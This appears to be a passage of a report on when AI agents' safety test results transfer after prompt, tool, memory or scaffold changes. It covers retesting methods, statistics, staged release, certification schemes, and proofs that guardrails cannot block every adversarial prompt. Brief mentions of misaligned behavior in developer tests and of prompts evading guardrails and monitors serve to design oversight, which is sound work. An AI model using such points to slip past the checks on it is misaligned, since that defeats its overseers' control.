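Developers mostly tie their commitments to new models. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release and a periodic risk report on all its models. It acknowledges in the system card that risks change as companies deploy models "in more and different contexts", but it doesn't publish either document in response to a customer adding a new tool.

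New evidence can also change an assessment. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low" because the incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) promises procedures to detect dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle". That phrase could cover a new scaffold that makes an old model more capable, but it doesn't specify which events would trigger a new test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is more specific about updates to the card itself, which may add new evaluations "as the model is improved or revised". OpenAI's tests of dots show that a new product can lead it to retest an old model.

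The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to the retailer's situation. It calls for developers to update their safety report on a model when its capabilities change materially, for example because it gains access to additional tools. But the model's developer usually won't know that one customer has added a refund tool, so the retailer needs its own rule for when to test again.

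Developers reuse earlier assessments even when the model changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 supports its view of the risk partly by comparing the model with Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed and which is at least as capable overall. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the later card's update on alignment risk as "a delta", meaning a change from an earlier assessment. Reusing assessments saves work, but small differences can add up over several releases. Anthropic's periodic risk reports partly address this by assessing all its models together.

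### Can a card support transfer?

A card can state that a test used Claude Code's default prompt and standard tools, but it has no procedure for deciding whether the result still holds with the retailer's prompt and tools. OpenAI could make that decision for dots because it had the model, the tests and both scaffolds. OpenAI explains that it focused on the risks of long-running, proactive work, but a customer couldn't turn that explanation into a rule for its own changes.

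Cards can also contain errors in the details that matter for transfer. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publication. It changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections, and those names indicate which safeguards were in place. It also changed the model setting listed for one benchmark from "max effort" to "high effort". OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health tests 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the tests. Mitchell and colleagues recognized that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, but honest writers can also make mistakes.

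Cards still seem necessary, because a deployer can't begin an impact analysis without a written list of what the tested system contained. The engineers who wrote Ariane 4's software did not record in the code why they had left one conversion unprotected, so those who reused the code on Ariane 5 could easily miss that the reason no longer applied. Recording test conditions in more detail would therefore improve cards more than discussing the results at greater length.

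Anthropic and OpenAI already use dated change logs, a simple improvement that lets a deployer check whether a developer has corrected a result since the deployer relied on it. Researchers have also tried to make cards more complete and easier to check. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) recommends nudging developers to document their models and making the documentation traceable. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) adapts model and data cards for certification under EU rules. Both papers cover models, so a card for an agent would need more fields.

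The retailer could keep such a card in a format a program can read. For each prompt, tool description and rule file, the card would hold a fingerprint, a short code that a program computes from the text and that changes if anyone edits a single character. For each test result, the card would list the parts of the system that the result depends on.

| March result | Parts it relies on | What the program reports in April |
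|---|---|---|
| The agent gave out no addresses in 200 conversations | Model, system prompt, all tool descriptions, simulated callers | System prompt and tool descriptions changed |
| The lookup tool returns the right order | Lookup code, order database format | No change |

The program could run after every edit and would also catch changes made outside the retailer, such as a supplier's new tool description. It couldn't separate important changes from trivial ones, so it would report a corrected typo the same way as the sentence that made agents unsafe in *History Anchors*. It would also miss any unlisted dependency.

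Developers could publish fingerprints of the prompts and tool descriptions they used in their tests. A customer could then check whether its agent uses exactly the same text, even if the developer doesn't want to publish the text itself.

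## Choosing what to retest after a change

A program that compares fingerprints can detect that the retailer's prompt and tools have changed since March, but someone still has to decide which tests to rerun. Aviation, medicine and ordinary software development each have part of a method for deciding this, and a company could combine the parts into one procedure.

### Seven steps

| Step | What the retailer does in April | Where the practice comes from |
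|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the configuration | Saves the prompt, tool descriptions, gate rules, model version and a copy of the memory | Version control, system cards |
| 2. Detect the change | Compares the live agent with the record every night and after every edit | Configuration management |
| 3. List the safety claims | Writes down its claims about addresses, forbidden payments, order lookups and the $500 limit | Safety cases |
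| 4. Mark each claim's premises as kept, broken or unknown | Finds that "same instructions" is broken | Change-impact analysis |
| 5. Rerun the affected tests and one end-to-end check | Repeats the address and payment tests, then runs whole conversations from greeting to refund | Regression testing |
| 6. Release in stages | Gives the new agent 1% of customers, then 10%, then all | Online software |
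| 7. Monitor | Checks every payment against the refund policy | Medical devices, computer security |

Each step is familiar in its own field, but no study has validated the whole sequence on agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that no comprehensive framework yet exists for handling run-to-run variation across prompts, models, tools, memory and outside environments. Cho and Gupta say a fair trial of selective retesting would assign local and broad changes at random, give every method the same information about dependencies, and measure both the resources used for retesting and the faults each method misses. They accept that simple version triggers might do just as well.

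The record in step 1 should include what the agent was approved to do. AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, calls this the operating envelope in its *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to an international financial regulators' body in July 2026. The envelope covers the tasks, users, tools, limits and approval rules within which the agent may work. AIUC would also record the scope and date of testing, the open findings, the person accountable, and the events that call for a new assessment.

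Changes are harder to detect when they overlap. In spring 2026, three changes made Claude Code worse even though the underlying models stayed the same. One was a line in the system prompt that asked for shorter answers. Anthropic says each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic could not reproduce the problems through staff use or its tests. According to InfoQ (2026), staff were using different builds from customers, one bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. A dated log of every change, with the share of users who received it, would make overlapping changes easier to tell apart.

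In step 4, the retailer's claims about addresses and forbidden payments have a broken premise because the instructions changed. For the claim that the lookup tool returns the right order, all the premises still hold. The claim about the $500 limit has an unknown premise until someone checks whether the new refund tool sends its requests through the gate. Under the transfer rule, an unknown premise has the same effect as a broken one.

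Rerunning a test doesn't always recreate the situation it was meant to check. *Chronicle* (2026) points out that a model's output can vary even at its least random setting, and that tools read outside data that may have changed since. A refund conversation that failed in March might not recur in April. *Chronicle* therefore argues for changing one component of a recorded run and keeping everything else fixed. This suits narrow questions, such as whether a new instruction changes the agent's next step after a particular tool result. But once the agent takes a step it did not take in the recording, the recording contains no tool result for that step.

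### Which results to keep

The table gives a default for each part of the agent and each kind of claim. "Keep" means citing the old result after confirming in writing that its premises still hold. "Spot-check" means running a small test of the premise in doubt, such as sending a few requests through the gate or running 60 conversations. "Retest" means repeating the original test at full size.

| Changed part | Inability | Tendency | Enforced limit | Strength of the evidence |
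|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Keep | Retest | Keep | Strong: controlled experiments with current models, though effects differ greatly between models |
| Scaffold | Spot-check | Retest | Spot-check | Strong that single models change, weak on the direction |
| Tools, new or altered | Retest | Retest | Retest | Moderate: refusals fell in all 11 models in one study, but the largest effects come from old models |
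| Permissions, widened | Retest | Retest | Retest | For inability and limits, follows from what the claims mean; for tendency, thin |
| Permissions, narrowed | Keep | Spot-check | Spot-check | Weak: a plausible argument with few measurements |
| Memory | Keep | Retest on a schedule | Keep | Moderate: large effects, but in tasks chosen to bring out harm |
| Retrieval sources | Spot-check | Retest for a new source, spot-check for an edited page | Keep | Strong for documents with harmful content; studies disagree about harmless ones |
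| Peer agents | Retest | Retest | Spot-check | Moderate: clear effects whose direction depends on the task and model |

The defaults are judgments drawn from separate experiments, and the retailer should override them when it knows more. "Keep" in the inability column applies only if the agent lacks the means, such as a payment tool. If the claim is that the agent lacks the skill, the retailer should retest, because a better prompt, scaffold or memory can make that claim false. Retrieval gets a spot-check in this column because an agent that "cannot reveal supplier prices" may never have received a document that lists them.

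Nearly every entry in the tendency column is some form of retest, so a way to choose which tests to rerun would save the most money. *CASPER* (2026) tries to provide one by dividing a test set into slices and ranking which to rerun first. Its experiments used revisions that developers had made to the prompt of Mini-swe-agent, a coding agent.

| Change | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|
| First prompt revision | 28 of 52 |
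| Second prompt revision | 12 of 60 |
| New model | 13 of 52 |
| New model from the same family | 7 of 52 |

The first prompt revision lowered performance on more than half the slices, about twice as many as replacing the model did. These are coding results, and some of the declines may be due to chance, but they are a warning to companies that retest only when the model changes. They also suggest that few slices may be safe to skip when retesting after a prompt edit.

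*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) starts from the same problem: knowing what changed in an agent doesn't directly show which test questions are affected. Its method runs part of the test set and uses each question's past results to estimate the full score. This is a sensible way to track quality at lower cost, but a weaker basis for release decisions because the study did not directly measure how well the method catches a decline. An average score could also stay level while one rare, serious failure becomes more common.

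Memory systems have clearer boundaries between their stages. *Capability-Driven Self-Evolution of Agent Memory* (2026) restarts the work at the earliest stage that a change affects. If the rule for ranking memories changes, the method can reuse the notes already extracted and indexed, but a new instruction for extracting notes means redoing that stage and everything after it. If someone edits code that several stages share, the method rebuilds the index as a precaution. These savings apply only to preparing the memory. Every change the paper lists still requires new answers from the model, and a safety test examines those answers.

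### The invoice example

Cho and Gupta's invoice agent is a case that favors selective retesting. After the agent's tax library changes, the company reruns three of the twelve checks and keeps the earlier results for the other nine. This saves 9*k* − *h* if each check costs *k* and the analysis costs *h*.

The saving disappears once *h* reaches 9*k*, which can easily happen because the price of a check varies so much. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for regression tests on agents, estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15. Yet the framework's own experiments took 7,605 runs and cost $227, about three cents each. Suppose each of the twelve checks takes 250 runs:

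| Price of a run | Cost of a check (*k*) | Most the analysis can save (9*k*) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.03 | $7.50 | $67.50 |
| $5 | $1,250 | $11,250 |

If each run costs three cents, an hour of an engineer's time on the analysis could cost more than running the nine skipped checks, but at $5 a run, skipping them could save enough to pay for several days of analysis.

The nine retained results do not show that the agent still processes a whole invoice correctly, so a company may also want an end-to-end check. If the company would also run this check after a full retest, its cost cancels out of the comparison. If only selective retesting requires the check, its cost belongs in *h*.

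Selective retesting is unsafe when the dependency map misses a dependency. Suppose the part that reads documents treats an invoice as misread whenever the printed tax differs from the calculated tax. The old library rounds a tax of $12.345 up to $12.35, but the new one rounds half cents to the nearest even cent, giving $12.34. The agent now rejects some invoices that it has read correctly. The dependency map has no link between reading and rounding, so the three reading checks are not rerun and their March passes stand. An end-to-end check would find the fault only if it included an invoice whose tax the two libraries round differently.

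A company can compare the saving with this risk. With *k* = $1,250 and *h* = $2,000, the saving is $9,250. If a fault that the skipped checks would have caught costs $200,000, skipping them loses money on average once the chance of such a fault exceeds about 4.6%. For a tax library with a well-tested map, the chance may well be lower. For an edit to a system prompt, I would not expect any map to justify assuming a chance that low.

 

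### What "no change" costs to establish

When the retailer reruns a test after an edit, it usually hopes to find no difference. Suppose the old agent passed 180 of 200 conversations and the new one passes 176. The pass rate fell from 90% to 88%, which could easily be chance. But at the usual 95% confidence level, the results are also compatible with a true fall of about 7 percentage points. Bhardwaj would call this inconclusive, a third verdict alongside pass and fail. The retailer should treat it as "unknown" in step 4.

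To rule out a fall of *d* at a pass rate of *p*, each version needs about this many independent runs:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

The first number sets a 5% limit on the chance of clearing a version that is worse by *d*. The second gives an 80% chance of clearing a version that is exactly as good as the old one. The table uses a 90% pass rate and the two prices from the invoice example.

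| Fall to rule out | Runs per version | Both versions at $0.03 a run | Both versions at $5 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pp | 110 | $7 | $1,100 |
| 5 pp | 450 | $27 | $4,500 |
| 2 pp | 2,800 | $170 | $28,000 |
| 1 pp | 11,100 | $670 | $111,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed. Even with 2,800 runs per version, one harmless edit in five will not be cleared, and the retailer will have to run more tests or drop the edit.

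Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the amount of testing needed. If the two versions get different results on only 5% of tasks, about 770 tasks are enough to rule out a 2-point fall. Sequential testing, which stops as soon as the evidence is clear, cut the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments, although these covered only three scenarios.

Bhardwaj also condenses each run into a "fingerprint" that records features of the agent's behavior, such as which tools it used and how much it reasoned. In the same experiments, comparing fingerprints detected 86% of regressions, while pass-or-fail results detected none. A changed fingerprint is a good reason to investigate, though the change may be harmless. An agent can also become less safe without its fingerprint changing, since a payment to an impostor can involve the same steps as a payment to a customer.

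Comparing pass rates is the wrong test for rare failures. If forbidden payments rise from one in a thousand conversations to ten in a thousand, the pass rate falls by only 0.9 points, well within a 2-point margin. To support its claim about forbidden payments, the retailer needs 3,000 runs of the new agent without one, regardless of the old agent's results.

### Retesting everything automatically

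The alternative to this analysis is to run the whole test suite after every change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of important cases and past failures that runs automatically whenever the model, prompt templates, retrieval ranking or a large part of the document collection changes. The tests check for broken constraints, such as weaker refusals or new leaks, and allow the wording of responses to vary.

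At three cents a run, a suite of 3,000 conversations costs $90, so the retailer should probably run the whole suite after each edit. At $5 a run, it costs $15,000, or $780,000 a year with weekly edits. In Bhardwaj's example, a suite of 50 scenarios with 100 runs each, enough to detect a 10-point fall in any scenario, would cost $25,000 to $75,000 each time.

A large suite also produces false alarms. If each of 50 scenarios has a 5% chance of falsely flagging a decline, at least one will do so after 92% of harmless changes. The retailer can set a stricter threshold for each scenario, but it then needs more runs to catch real declines. A sensible compromise is to rerun only the flagged scenarios before drawing a conclusion.

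Automated retesting still requires judgment. A fixed test suite from March has no test for a refund tool added in April, so someone has to work out which new claims need testing. Many companies seem to want a person involved. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey of organizations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% let some changes go live on automated test results alone or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect who answered.

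According to InfoQ, Anthropic responded to the Claude Code problems with plans to run a broader set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to add waiting periods and gradual releases.

### Releasing in stages

A gradual release provides evidence from real customers, but slowly. If the retailer handles 1,000 conversations a day and gives the new agent 1% of them, a week with no observed failures covers 70 conversations and rules out only failure rates above about 4%. A month with no observed failures at 10% covers 3,000 conversations and supports a claim of at most one failure in a thousand, provided the retailer would have noticed every failure.

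If an operator notices only one failure in ten, about ten will occur on average by the time it notices the first, however slowly it releases the agent. A small first stage mainly helps by limiting further failures while staff withdraw the agent. Suppose the new agent would handle about 1,000 conversations a day at full release, fails in 5% of them, and takes a day to withdraw. That day would bring about 50 more failures at full release, but an average of 0.5 if the agent were handling only 1% of conversations.

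### Could monitoring replace certificates?

If an agent changes every week, a company might give up on certificates and monitor the agent continuously instead. NIST, the US standards agency, gave this idea some support on June 9, 2026, when it announced a mathematical proof that it says shows no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. It recommended moving to continuous monitoring and updating.

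*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) treats guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the program can verify. Its main theorem is that no such checker can confirm every true statement related to the prompts a policy blocks.

The proof adapts a well-known argument about the limits of mathematics, using statements of the form "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". There are infinitely many blocked prompts but only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, so the statement is true of some blocked prompts. If the checker could confirm it for one of them, a simple program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found that prompt, and output it. Writing down *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits, so for a large *n* the search program is shorter than *n* bits. It would therefore output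 a prompt that no program that short can output, which is a contradiction.

A second theorem covers real systems, where prompts have a maximum length. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about program length is false, so a checker makes no mistake by not confirming it.

The argument establishes that a checker can't confirm every true fact about the lengths of programs that produce blocked prompts. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that conclusion requires a further step, because a guardrail can block a prompt without using any information about program length. A guardrail that blocks every prompt satisfies the theorem's conditions, and no prompt can evade it. Such a guardrail would be useless, but it shows that the theorem alone doesn't guarantee a successful attack.

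*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. The retailer's gate can enforce the $500 refund limit exactly, because a program can easily decide whether a refund exceeds it. For policies that no algorithm can decide, better engineering can't provide both guarantees. The paper notes that this doesn't establish how often guardrails fail in practice, or that they are ineffective.

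Neither result favors monitoring over certificates. Vassilev counts monitoring, auditing and logging among the guardrails, so any limit on filters also applies to monitors. His practical advice, which is separate from the proof, is to have testers search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly "when, not if" an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

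Ordinary evidence supports that advice. Attackers find new methods, agents' memories grow and suppliers edit their tools, and a certificate can't account for changes that happen after it is issued. *The times, they are a-changing* (Liles, 2026) proposes continuous independent assurance for security products for similar reasons, but acknowledges that research still has to show what works and what it costs.

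The main objection is that monitoring detects harm only after it has begun. A monitor that blocks actions before they happen avoids this problem, but it is an enforced limit, and someone has to test it before release. Monitoring can therefore replace repeated certification only for mistakes the retailer can reverse. A leaked address can't be reversed, so the retailer needs evidence before the new agent serves any customers, and monitoring can only show whether the agent's behavior still matches that evidence.

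### What certification schemes require after a change

Existing schemes already combine certificates with repeated testing, but they differ in who decides whether a change matters.

| Scheme | What happens on a change | Regular checks |
|---|---|---|
| UL Solutions | The customer reports every product change, and UL decides whether to assess it | Annual surveillance, three-year certificate |
| AIUC-1 | The company defines which changes need approval, tests those internally and records who approved them | Outside tests at least every three months, 12-month certificate |
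| AgentCertified | Recertification after a major model update, a new tool, a new group of users or a measured drift in behavior | Monitoring against a set threshold |

AgentCertified is a small private scheme, so its list deserves less weight than the other two. The list would cover the retailer's refund tool, but it would cover the new instruction only if the instruction caused enough drift to cross the threshold.

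The July 2026 text of AIUC-1, which AIUC attached to its consultation response, gives examples of changes that should need approval. They include a different model, material changes to the system prompt, added or removed guardrails, changes to the user's workflow, and other changes with a material effect, such as a 10% shift in test performance. Tools, memory, retrieval sources and peer agents are not among the examples, although a company could add them. All four are in the longer list of "material changes" that AIUC recommends to financial institutions in the same response. AIUC-1 would be stronger if it adopted that list.

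The 10% example is also a poor guide for safety claims. If forbidden payments rose from 0.1% of conversations to 5%, the agent would be making fifty times as many, but the pass rate would fall only from 99.9% to 95%, about halfway to the threshold.

Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from a certified vendor, adds that the certificate stays valid only if the quarterly tests take place. Quarterly testing is frequent for product certification, but a company that edits its agent weekly could release about a dozen versions between outside tests. For each version, customers would depend on the company's own judgment of which changes count as material.

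Repeating the full certification process after each change isn't realistic. Schellman, the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor, says the process typically takes four to eight weeks and includes an initial gap review, time to fix the gaps, technical tests and then the audit. AIUC's own team helps the client fix the gaps before it runs the tests, which adds to the conflict of interest that critics have already pointed out.

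AIUC recommends a targeted reassessment instead of a full one when a company can show which parts of the system a change doesn't affect. It also recommends that the company trace each change to the risks, controls, tests and approvals involved, and revisit the decision to deploy if the agent moves outside its operating envelope. The retailer's refund tool clearly moves the agent outside that envelope. The instruction to settle complaints quickly might not, because the agent's tasks, tools and limits stay the same. To catch that change, the retailer would have to ask which of its test results depended on the old wording.
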